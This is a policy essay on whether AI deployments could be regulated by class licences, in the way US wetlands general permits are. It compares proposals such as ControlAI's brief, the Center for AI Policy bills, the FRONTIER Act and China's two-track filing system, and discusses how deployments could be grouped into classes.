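# Class licences for AI deployments: one permit for many similar uses

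## What a class licence is and how it differs from an individual one

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. To get an individual licence, an applicant describes one activity to an official, who examines it and then approves it, refuses it or approves it with conditions. With a class licence, the regulator describes a kind of activity, sets conditions, and publishes a standing permission for everyone whose activity fits the description and meets the conditions. US environmental law has used class licences, usually called "general permits" there, since the 1970s. They now cover work such as building a boat ramp or shoring up a riverbank.

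Class licences are relevant to AI because a single model can end up inside thousands of products. A regulator would need an enormous staff to approve each product, but would have little control over them if it approved none. Nobody appears to have drafted a complete class licence for AI yet, so its parts have to come from AI licensing proposals, US export controls and older permit systems. The older systems have by far the longest record, which makes the mechanics easiest to learn from wetlands permits.

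### Models, weights and deployments

An AI model is a program whose abilities come from training rather than from hand-written rules. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how a model starts as random values with no abilities and is trained on massive amounts of data until it can write software or pass the bar exam. The learned numbers after training are the model's weights. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and some developers let anyone download theirs.

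The developer is the firm that trains the model, and the deployer is the firm that puts it to use. One firm may be both. A deployment is the use of the model in a particular product or service, together with its tools, safeguards and users. A bank's help-desk assistant and a hospital's note-taker are separate deployments with different risks, even if they run on identical weights.

Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, considered licences at up to three points: the data centre, training and deployment. In his example, OpenAI would train a model and then apply for a licence to deploy it, which would be an individual licence. A class licence for deployments would spare most deployers that application, but it would not settle whether the developer had needed a licence to train the model.

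### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the user does before starting | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | Nothing; the activity lies outside the scheme |
| Registration | Gives its name and says what it is doing | Nothing, though it now has a list |
| Class licence | Checks that the activity fits the description and conditions, and sometimes registers as well | Once, for the whole class |
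| Individual licence | Applies and waits | Each case on its own facts |

Registration can stand alone, as in the table, but it is more useful as a way to come under a class licence. The user tells the regulator, before or after starting, that it is relying on the licence. Only some class licences require this step.

A class licence that doesn't require registration can look the same as an exemption to the user, who simply starts work in both cases. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016, abridged from their 2014 article) explain that a regulator cannot single out an exempt project and bring it back under supervision. With a class licence it can, and it can also use the licence terms to require information and set performance standards. A class licence lets a firm act by default until the regulator stops it, whereas an individual licence requires the regulator's agreement first.

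Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, titled *Permits for dredged or fill material* in the U.S. Code, governs the dumping of soil, rock and similar material into rivers and wetlands. Congress exempted normal farming, such as ploughing and seeding, so a farmer needs no permission for it. Someone building a boat ramp does need permission, which a general permit usually provides.

An arrangement's label is a poor guide to what kind it is. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, uses "permit" for any permission that an agency grants at its discretion under a statute, that a court can review, and that allows something a statute would otherwise prohibit. This includes permissions that the agency calls "conditional exemptions".

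### The life of a class licence

The US Army Corps of Engineers runs the section 404 permit programme, and its nationwide permits are class licences for the whole country. The current set is in the Corps' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), which renewed 56 permits and added one.

Writing a class licence begins with describing the activities it covers. Some of the Corps's 57 classes are narrow, such as mooring buoys or cranberry production, while others are broad, such as commercial and institutional developments. In 2026 the Corps added data centres, including those for AI, to its examples of commercial and institutional developments, and expected the change to have no effect on the number of permit users.

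Thirty-two general conditions apply across the set of permits, on matters from soil erosion to endangered species. Regional engineers may add their own conditions, but only to make a permit stricter. The Corps then has to publish the permits. It proposed the 2026 set in June 2025, received comments from more than 450 states, tribes, organisations and individuals over 30 days, and issued the final text in January with a decision document for each permit. It dropped one existing permit, for fish farming.

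Under some permits, users read the terms, check that they comply, and start. Under others, they must first send the local Corps office a notice describing the project. If the office does not answer within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, the user may in most cases go ahead. The user must wait for written approval if, for example, the work might affect an endangered species or a historic site. The official who reads the notice can confirm that the permit applies, add conditions for that project, or require an individual permit. This last option, the call-in power, lets the regulator keep a class fairly wide without having to accept every unusual project that fits the wording.

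Once a permit is in force, Corps offices monitor how heavily people use it within an area such as a watershed, and can suspend it there if harm begins to accumulate. Much of their information comes from the roughly 25,000 notices and voluntary requests for confirmation they evaluate each year. All 57 permits expire on 15 March 2031, five years after they took effect, which is the longest term Congress allows.

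### The test in section 404(e)

The Corps may not write a general permit for whatever it likes. Under section 404(e) the Secretary of the Army, who acts through the Corps, must first determine that the activities in a category

- are similar in nature,
- will each cause only minimal adverse environmental effects when considered separately, and
- will have only minimal cumulative adverse effect on the environment.

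One review can stand in for thousands if the activities are similar, because findings about a typical one then hold for the rest. The two findings on harm limit the damage when a case turns out worse than typical, and the cumulative one also addresses the risk that many small harms add up to a large one. The Corps defines cumulative effects as the collective effects of all activities under one permit, in one region, over the permit's term. The Secretary may also revoke or modify a permit, after offering the opportunity for a public hearing, on finding that the activities harm the environment or that individual permits would suit them better.

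Many people who commented on the 2026 permits complained that the categories lumped dissimilar activities together. The Corps replied that Congress had not fixed how broad a category may be, and that it reads the phrase broadly "for practical implementation of this general permit program". That answer is candid but rather weak, because the similarity finding ought to limit what the agency can group together for convenience. If the agency can stretch a category as far as it finds practical, protection has to come mostly from the findings on harm.

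*General permits*, a regulation in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal rules), partly fixes this by requiring that the activities be similar in their impact on water quality and the aquatic environment as well as in their nature. Two boat ramps are similar in nature, but one may sit in a spawning ground. Likewise, two chatbots can share a design and a model while one answers questions about train times and the other about medication. An AI regulator borrowing the test would want the stricter wording. It would also have to create its own measure of "minimal", since AI has no obvious counterpart to acres of lost wetland.

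### When a class licence makes sense

Biber and Ruhl turned much the same test into a default rule for any regulator, based on how much harm the activity may do and how much one instance differs from the next. They recommend general permits where harm and variance are both low, individual permits (which they call "specific" permits) where both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. An individual review lets the regulator tailor the permit, but it takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if a closer look would change the answer enough to matter. For a small and uniform activity, it rarely would.

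Biber and Ruhl then list reasons to depart from the default. Some concern the people who need permission. The cost of an application is largely fixed, so it burdens a small firm more than a large one. Others concern whether the agency needs new information about each instance, public participation, or the help with enforcement that individual permits provide. There are also political reasons, because people resist filling in forms for things they have always done. Biber and Ruhl advise against moving to general permits for one of these reasons alone, especially a political one.

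ACUS's Recommendation 2015-4 follows similar lines, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because Biber and Ruhl were consultants on the project that led to it. It puts more weight on the agency's budget. A class licence is expensive at the start, when the regulator has to study the whole class and defend its findings, and cheap afterwards. Individual licences are the reverse. ACUS therefore treats an agency's inability to pay for the design work as a reason to lean towards individual permits, and suggests a hybrid where the factors conflict.

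Hybrids of class and individual licences carry a legal risk, at least under US law. A regulator can move gradually towards individual review by asking entrants for more information or checking their notices more closely. But Biber and Ruhl point out that rights to a hearing or to judicial review do not increase gradually. At some point a court may decide that the agency is in effect issuing a separate order for each entrant, and then the full procedure applies. Biber and Ruhl do not claim to know where that point is.

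Under the harm-and-variance rule, a help-desk assistant looks like a good candidate for a class licence and a system that designs pathogens looks like a hopeless one. But the rule assumes that variance stays fixed, which fits AI less well. A mooring buoy stays the same after it enters a class, whereas a deployer can give its assistant new tools or fine-tune the model (train it further so that its behaviour changes) a week later. A licence for AI would have to cover such changes, which moves even fairly low-risk deployments towards the middle of the range.

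### What the saving buys, and what it gives up

Class licences appeal to regulators because they can save reviewers' time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 AI deployments need permission. If each needed a 40-hour individual review, the work would take 800,000 hours, or 500 reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. If the regulator instead spent 4,000 hours writing a class licence and one hour on each entrant, the work would take 24,000 hours, or 15 reviewers.

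The class licence saves 39 hours per deployment, so it makes up for the 4,000 hours of drafting after about 103 entrants. The call-in power affects the total workload much more than drafting does. If the regulator calls in one entrant in twenty for a full 40-hour review, the workload grows by 40,000 hours and the staff rises from 15 to 40, still about a twelfth of the original 500.

Real savings look smaller, roughly twofold to fivefold. In the 2024 fiscal year the Corps took 55 days on average to process a notice under a nationwide permit, against 253 days for a standard individual permit. It estimates that an applicant spends $5,289 to $17,631 on a nationwide permit and $21,157 to $42,314 on an individual permit affecting up to three acres of wetland, based on 2001 figures adjusted for inflation. These comparisons cover waiting time and applicants' money, not reviewers' hours. They may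 understate the savings because the 55-day average leaves out people who start work without sending a notice. They may also overstate them because bigger and harder projects end up on the individual track and would take longer under any procedure.

A regulator that issues a class licence gives up scrutiny of each case. *Vetoing General Permits* (Gerrish, 2022) contrasts the proposed Pebble Mine, with a pit of up to 6.9 square miles, with similar but smaller projects. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the mine individually and in effect vetoed it, while the smaller projects, Gerrish writes, go ahead every day without any environmental review. The Army Corps of Engineers would dispute that, because it assesses each nationwide permit nationally and then region by region before people use it. But those reviews cover the class of projects, and where a permit requires no notice, no official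 looks at a particular site unless something draws attention to it. A drafting error in a class licence also affects more projects than an error in a single review, because it lets in every project that fits the faulty description.

Practising lawyers have been harsher. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept Biber and Ruhl's theory but say that in practice agencies such as the Corps often abuse general permits. Two of the three work for an environmental law group and so are not neutral, but Biber and Ruhl concede part of the case against general permits. They report the criticism that wide use of general permits under section 404 made violations hard to find and prosecute, and they accept that when a permit requires no notice, the agency doesn't know who is doing the work.

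A class licence also makes it harder for outsiders to learn about individual cases. Under the Clean Water Act's separate programme for pollution discharges, any interested person may ask the agency to require an individual permit for a particular project. Biber and Ruhl doubt that this right helps much, because a neighbour would have to read the notices regularly to learn that the project existed.

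## Proposals that would give AI deployments a class licence

Several AI licensing proposals would let some deployments begin without an official examining each one. They use other terms for a class licence: automatic approval, a fast track, a notice that officials may choose not to follow up, or an exemption. None has all the parts of a Corps of Engineers wetlands permit. The parts most often missing are an expiry date and a rule on transferring the permission.

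### Licensing the model or licensing its use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for regulating the most capable models, usually called frontier models. Dangerous abilities can arise in them unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities are hard to keep from spreading. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some way of making firms comply when they develop and deploy a model. Licensing either stage is one way to secure compliance. Smith's later scheme would also license data centres.

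Class licences are mostly relevant to deployment, where regulators would face thousands of cases instead of the handful they would face at the development stage. Few firms can afford a frontier training run, so a regulator could plausibly review every one. But to license development, officials have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. At deployment they can test the finished model, but by then its weights exist and someone can steal them.

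Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* (2022), a slightly older proposal, sorts AI systems into four levels by how much permission they need. A system that answers queries from internal data needs no permit, and the permit is "optional" for one that also draws on outside data, such as the internet. The permit is optional or mandatory for systems that run with minimal human intervention, and mandatory for those with long-term autonomy, self-replication or more than human intelligence. If a licence is permission to do something otherwise forbidden, an optional permit would work more like a quality mark. The levels are also dated, because chatbots now routinely draw on the internet.

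### Approval when capability does not rise

The closest thing to a class licence for AI deployments is one line in a short policy brief. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models that take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train,
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and
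- an application licence for developers who build on a model that already has a licence.

Someone seeking a training licence would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a dangerous system. Holders of a compute licence would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The application licence is mainly meant to catch changes that make an approved model more capable, so the regulator would automatically approve applications "with no significant capability upgrades".

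This design helps because the regulator reviews the underlying model individually before a firm uses it to build, for example, a help-desk assistant. Automatic approval then only has to cover what the firm added.

Some prohibitions apply to everyone, including developers below the thresholds. ControlAI would ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that can escape their environment or reach outside networks to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, AI that improves or develops other AI, and "unbounded" systems, which have no safety case (a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities). Read literally, the ban on unbounded systems is hard to reconcile with automatic approval, since every application would need a safety case but nobody would have to check it. The UK edition of ControlAI's brief is a little looser and bans only systems for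 which no one can make a robust safety case. It also omits the international edition's sentence on revoking the licences of developers who break the prohibitions, though in both editions a board can order the shutdown of a model or an application.

Neither edition defines "significant", though the rule depends heavily on the word. They also don't specify who measures the upgrade, whether the firm files anything before approval takes effect, or what the regulator compares the upgraded system with. The comparison matters because a developer can raise capability in steps. Suppose the regulator treats a gain of five points on a hacking test as significant, and a firm updates its product six times, gaining four points each time. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, the product ends up 24 points above the licensed model without a review. For ControlAI's rule to work, the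 regulator must compare each version with the licensed model, which would trigger a review at the second update.

A capability test also misses dangers that come from the setting. A model has the same abilities in a chat window and at a hospital's triage desk, so both deployments would pass. ControlAI may intend this, since it is concerned with catastrophe rather than ordinary product safety, but automatic approval would not be evidence that a deployment is safe for the people using it.

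### A fast track for named uses

A regulator can instead define the class by what the system is for. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) takes this approach. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote it as a model bill for members of Congress to borrow from. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

The bill has four levels of concern. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations starts as low-concern and faces no restrictions. Above that threshold, a system is medium-concern, and its developer must register the training plan, test the system every month, and report and stop training if it scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks. A high-concern system has a capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier. A new federal agency would define an "extremely high-concern" level within 12 months and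 write the rules for deploying such systems within 30 months.

High-concern systems need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment, although a grandfather clause covers existing systems. A deployment permit covers one final version of a model for a specific set of users, and the holder has to reapply after substantially changing either. A randomly chosen three-member panel decides each application, normally within 60 days. The panel considers, among other things, whether the developer can trace the system and shut it down, and whether later fine-tuning or plug-ins could make it more dangerous.

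The fast track has no fee and replaces the full application with a form of under two pages. Uses that should qualify include self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, searching for mineral deposits, search engines and image generators. Thezvi's account does not cover how closely officials would read the form or how quickly they would respond.

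Thezvi, who liked much of the bill, objected that access to a fast track should depend mostly on what a system can do, not on what its owner uses it for. He saw the argument for leaving alone a firm that fine-tunes a general model for its recommendation engine, but he worried that others would abuse the loophole. Jules Robins, who read the bill at thezvi's request, also worried that a powerful model trained for a narrow task might pick up broad abilities. Forecasting supply and demand well, for instance, may require a model of much of the world.

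The list of uses mixes systems that should be treated differently. A weather model trained only on weather data can do little besides forecast weather, whatever its owner intends. A recommendation engine built by fine-tuning a general model may keep most of the general model's abilities, in which case only the owner's promise limits it to recommendations. A short form is reasonable for the weather model, but for the recommendation engine it is reasonable only if somebody has already reviewed the general model.

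### Notice first, and review only sometimes

The U.S. Congress's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill from December 2024 that is now defunct, has no permit at all. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that people in the United States can use, provided they are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or hacking. Anyone seeking to deploy one would

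1. test it with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department,
2. send the office the results with a written notice, and
3. go ahead unless the Under Secretary in charge prohibited the deployment.

The Under Secretary "may" start a review after receiving the notice, and has 90 days to finish it. A model can be prohibited only if it is found to pose insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison, and other failures to comply, such as not sending the notice, would bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

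The Senate bill's procedure is much like the Corps's notice procedure, including the call-in power, but weaker. The bill has no equivalent of the Corps's 45-day wait and leaves timelines to later regulations. Without those regulations, a developer could release a model the day after sending its notice and receive a prohibition three months later, which would be far too late if the weights were downloadable. The bill also sets no criteria for choosing which notices to review, so in practice the choice might depend on how many staff the office could hire with its $50 million.

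The Senate bill uses a better baseline for judging a model than ControlAI's brief does. Its baseline is what a person could do to create one of these threats without access to any covered model. This is steadier than comparing a model with its previous version, although the baseline would still rise as models just below the threshold improved.

The bill would not affect most deployers, because it defines "deploy" as a covered model's developer giving others access to the model outside the developer's own custody. A bank that builds an assistant on a rented model therefore deploys nothing under the bill. But "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, so a bank that lightly fine-tuned one and offered the result to customers might owe the government the same evaluation as the company that trained it. The bill has no lighter path for that bank, and a class licence would suit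 this kind of case.

### Leaving out smaller developers

Later proposals rely less on short forms and more on the size of the developer. The Responsible AI Act, a bill that the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced in April 2025, exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications. The 2024 proposal would have required a two-page form for such narrow systems. Under the 2025 bill, all other developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

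An audit of this kind is still an individual review, though private staff do most of the work. Like a class licence, it saves officials time, but it does not save the developer time. A firm that builds on someone else's model may also spend almost nothing on training, and the announcement as worded would exempt it however it used the model.

The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House in July 2026, licenses the auditors and not the models. Duties depend mostly on how large the developer is, an approach known as entity-based regulation:

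| Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, get a yearly compliance audit and keep a disclosure statement on file |
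| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed auditor to assess its risk controls at least every six months |

No developer has to wait for approval. A large developer may not deploy without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the government gets a list of firms and no information about what their models do.

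Because the size tests require both high revenue and high spending, a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $40 million would fall into the lowest tier. This is strange for a bill about catastrophic risk, since a company with few customers can still train a dangerous model. The sponsors included the tiers to spare small firms. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying the bill lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

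Under the FRONTIER Act, the government's main way to stop a deployment is an emergency order, which requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, which is the closest the Act comes to dividing deployments into classes. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill but wanted the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

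The bill's text may change. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. By December his co-author, Lori Trahan, was reportedly reworking the bill and might advance it without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems.

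Class licences for AI deployments might fall to the states rather than the federal government. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger discussion draft. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that this draft would set federal rules for developing frontier models and largely leave deployment and consumer uses to the states. The Forum doubts that the line between development and deployment is easy to draw. Fine-tuning blurs that line because it is further training that a deployer often does for one product.

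Other bills of the period are less relevant to class licences. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would set up testing of frontier models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also relays a report that the White House was considering an industry-backed watchdog to vet models, modelled on the body that polices US stockbrokers.

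### How the proposals compare

A blank cell means the proposal has no rule on that point. For the two Center for AI Policy bills, it means the point is missing from both thezvi's account and the Center's announcement.

| Proposal | Passes without full review | Kept out | Term | Passing the licence on | Passing the weights on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Applications of a licensed model with no significant capability upgrade | Larger upgrades; prohibited capabilities | | | |
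| Center for AI Policy, 2024, in thezvi's account | Listed uses, on a short form | Other high-concern systems | | | Holder needs a permit for each set of weights |
| Senate bill of 2024 | Covered models that officials choose not to review | Models prohibited after review | | | Giving others access counts as deployment |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Developers spending under $1 billion on training; narrow AI | All other frontier systems | | | |
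| FRONTIER Act | All deployments, with disclosure | Whatever an emergency order covers | One year, for the disclosure statement | New statement when a model changes owner | Release can require a new public report |

The empty columns are more worrying for AI than for boat ramps. A permission with no end date still covers a product after the evidence behind it is out of date, and AI models are improving so fast that this could happen within months. The FRONTIER Act's yearly renewal updates the developer's contact details but doesn't review any earlier judgement about its models.

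### Whether a class tier reopens the gap

When each use needs its own permit, a single change to a product can require several new ones. Suppose a developer substantially changes one high-concern model eight times a year, serves three groups of users, and needs a deployment permit for each group. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 scheme, it could need eight training permits, eight weights permits and 24 deployment permits, or 40 panel decisions a year. If most of the changes are trivial, most of those decisions would be too. Thezvi wondered whether officials would approve trivial changes quickly and focus on new dangers. A class licence would define in advance which changes are trivial.

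Published criteria would help even for frontier models. In August 2026, weeks after the government lifted export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A written class description lets a firm check whether its product qualifies and a court check whether the regulator followed the description.

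The objection to a class tier is that it works only if the problems that made licensing seem necessary have already been solved. A class defined by capability requires the regulator to know what the model can do, but *Frontier AI Regulation* starts from the observation that dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly. A class defined by use requires people to keep to the declared use, which is hard to guarantee once a model is released. Conditions of any kind bind only people the regulator can find, so they stop working once the weights have spread.

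This objection is strong against the 2024 fast track. The short form was available for all four permits, so a high-concern model could in principle go from hardware to release without ever getting a full review. Lying on an application would be a felony, which should deter a firm that plans to cheat, but not one whose product gradually moves away from the use stated on the form. The objection is weaker against ControlAI's automatic approval because a full review of the underlying model comes first. If that review misses a dangerous ability, though, every application built on the model inherits it.

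But the objection applies only where a class licence would replace individual review, and in most of these proposals it would replace an exemption. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require every covered developer to submit to federal testing before deploying, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill set similar thresholds in money. Exempt developers have no conditions to meet, and the regulator has no power to call them in for review. A class licence would create a new gap in oversight if it covered deployments that would otherwise get individual review, but it would narrow the existing gap if it covered deployments that would otherwise be exempt. In that case, the small firms that Franklin wanted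 to protect would bear the burden of reading the conditions and perhaps registering.

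## Deciding which deployments count as the same class

A regulator that examines one typical deployment and then licenses thousands relies on the rest resembling it. Drug regulators have an easier version of this problem, because the tablets in a pharmacy contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) includes having a unit that everyone can identify, the molecule, among the conditions that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve medicines.

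AI has no clear unit for a regulator to approve. Once a developer releases a model, other firms can fine-tune it or build scaffolding around it (software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools). Either step can change the risk, so Carpenter and Ezell find it hard to say what should count as a "new" product that needs approval. Conversely, a newly trained model might not deserve to count as new if its design and data are much the same as an old one's.

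Similarity still matters after approval because regulators learn from accidents by pooling reports about comparable products. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients with the same hip implant. Suppose an AI regulator receives 300 complaints about chatbots giving wrong medical advice. If all the chatbots run on one model with similar instructions, the complaints probably stem from a single fault that the developer can fix. But if each chatbot combines a different model, instructions and tools, the regulator learns little beyond the fact that chatbots make mistakes.

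Carpenter and Ezell don't think the problem of defining a unit to regulate is permanent. In drug regulation, the law partly created the unit by defining categories such as the "investigational new drug". An AI regulator would have to do the same for deployments, and it could group them by model version, use, tools and autonomy, kind of user, or operator.

### Lines around the model

The simplest class is every deployment that runs on the same version of a model. These deployments share their weights, so a dangerous ability or a flaw that testers find in one probably exists in all of them. But the class ignores what each deployer adds and how much computing the model may spend on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so two deployments of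 one version can differ in ability.

Version names are also easy to abuse, because the developer chooses them. It could release a heavily retrained model under the old name, and all its customers would stay in the class. But if any change to the weights ended membership, the regulator would receive 120,000 new registrations a year for a model that is updated monthly and used in 10,000 deployments, nearly all of them about trivial changes.

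The regulator could instead use a measurable property of the model. Most of the US bills, and ControlAI's brief, use training compute, the number of operations used in training. Compute is a proxy for danger because it is easier to measure and the two are supposed to rise together. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they argue that compute is becoming less closely connected to risk.

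SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No research showed that models above that line were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters saw it as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the line. A class open to every model under 10^26 operations would have admitted o1-mini without testing.

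Compute is also hard to measure. Developers once spent about 99% of it on the main training run, but by 2025 observers estimated that 10 to 20% went to later training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other open questions, such as whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Each has several defensible answers, so a firm can look for a way of counting that keeps its model just under the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Regular updates would fix that, but they would not help if compute no longer tracks ability.

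Measuring dangerous abilities directly would avoid the proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if duties start when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. This is a good argument against using ability to trigger regulation, but a weaker one against using it to decide which models can join a class. The regulator can refuse to admit untested models, so a developer would gain nothing by not looking.

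### Lines around the deployment

Grouping deployments by use separates a chatbot that answers questions about train times from one that answers questions about medication. Thezvi's objection to the 2024 fast track, that a declared use does not limit what a general model can do, also applies here. The wording of the use is another weak point. Texas's HB 1709, a bill legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI "decisions" that materially affected someone's access to things such as jobs or insurance. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. A class licence that excluded "employment decisions" in similar words might exclude that advertisement too.

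A use rule can also fail without anyone lying, for example when a deployer declares a customer-service assistant and customers start asking it for legal advice. The rule works best when the product enforces it, for instance by letting the assistant answer only from the shop's own documents.

Tools and autonomy cover what a deployment can do without a person approving each step, such as sending an email, spending money or running code. This dividing line is the most useful one against damage to computers, money and records. It doesn't help against harm done through words alone, since a tutor needs no tools to give a child dangerous advice. It can also miss what several systems do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a capable agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone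 but not in combination.

A deployer could evade the limits of a class by splitting one powerful agent into several modest ones that pass work to each other, or by listing a harmless-sounding tool such as a "web browser", which can operate a bank's website. It is therefore safer for a class description to list permitted actions instead of tool names, and to count any other AI systems the deployment can instruct. The description also needs to define human approval, because someone who approves 400 actions in an afternoon provides little supervision.

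The kind of user matters because the same answer can be harmless to an engineer and dangerous to a ten-year-old. But a child can type in a false birth date. Defining a class by who receives the service also leaves out deployments with no outside users, including some with access to a company's most sensitive systems.

A class can also consist of everything that one operator runs. This is the only way of drawing classes that separates two firms with identical products when only one of them keeps its passwords safe and reads its error reports. But it ignores differences between products, so a firm's train-times assistant and its medication assistant would be in the same class. An operator can also take a risky product out of its class by moving it into a subsidiary or paying a contractor to run it. And deployers can be poor sources of evidence, since Carpenter and Ezell note that they often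 lack the expertise, money and inside information to test a model as rigorously as its developer could.

No line is enough alone, but requiring a match on all five would defeat the purpose of class licences. Suppose each line has four possible values, which makes 4^5, or 1,024, classes. In the earlier invented example, with 20,000 deployments and 4,000 hours to draft each licence, the average class would hold about 20 deployments, far fewer than the roughly 103 needed to recover the drafting time. Writing all 1,024 licences would take about 4.1 million hours, five times as long as reviewing every deployment individually. Later licences would be quicker to write because they could borrow from earlier ones, but they would have to be much quicker for the scheme to save time overall.

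Defining a class by upper limits on what its deployments may do settles most questions about which deployments belong to it. If the limit is "may read customer records but not change them", a deployment that can't read records at all still fits. The regulator then needs a separate class only where it wants different conditions.

### China's two tracks

China already sorts AI services by whether they add a new model or only call one that officials have reviewed. Its 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. Those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must go through one of two procedures. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the phrase generally covers all public-facing generative AI products.

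The heavier procedure is filing, which the national regulator completes. ChinaTalk reports that it involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. The lighter procedure, registration with a local office, is for apps and features that directly call a filed model, through an application programming interface (API, a connection that lets one program use another) or in some other way.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services in China had completed filing and 955 apps or features had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so China added 497 filings and 520 registrations in ten months. In September and October,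 224 registrations and 133 filings were completed.

The light track is growing faster but is still smaller. That is odd, because registrations should far outnumber filings if a few reviewed models supported many simple apps. Many firms may alter their models and so have to file, or many small apps may never register, but we can't tell which from the totals.

A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists what applicants hand over. The main difference between the tracks is that registration needs no safety assessment report. The rest of the list is long for a light procedure:

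- the service agreement and privacy policy,
- rules for labelling training data,
- a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions,
- details of the API, and
- test accounts with and without the app's additional content filtering.

The paired accounts are a clever requirement, because they let officials compare what the product shows users with what it would produce without its extra filter. Most of the list concerns content, though, and it leaves out which actions the app can take by itself.

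Chinese registration is stricter than it sounds. The Guangzhou guide says that an app receives its number after passing a review, so officials still decide each case, though with less paperwork. The guide also describes one procedure for both tracks, including technical tests by the provincial office and a second review by the national one, whereas the Cyberspace Administration of China leaves registration to local offices. It is therefore unclear how much testing a registered app gets. A true class licence would drop the decision on each app and keep the rest, including the rule that a launched app must display the name and number of the model behind it. That rule takes little effort to follow and would let a regulator trace a faulty model to the products that use it.

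The number may not identify the version, however. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found that the Chinese registers list models by family, so two quite different DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, share one entry, and updates are mostly invisible. The November notice is consistent with this, as it records a change of details for only one filed service in two months. An app could switch to a much more capable model in the same family and keep its registration.

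### When a change takes a deployment out of its class

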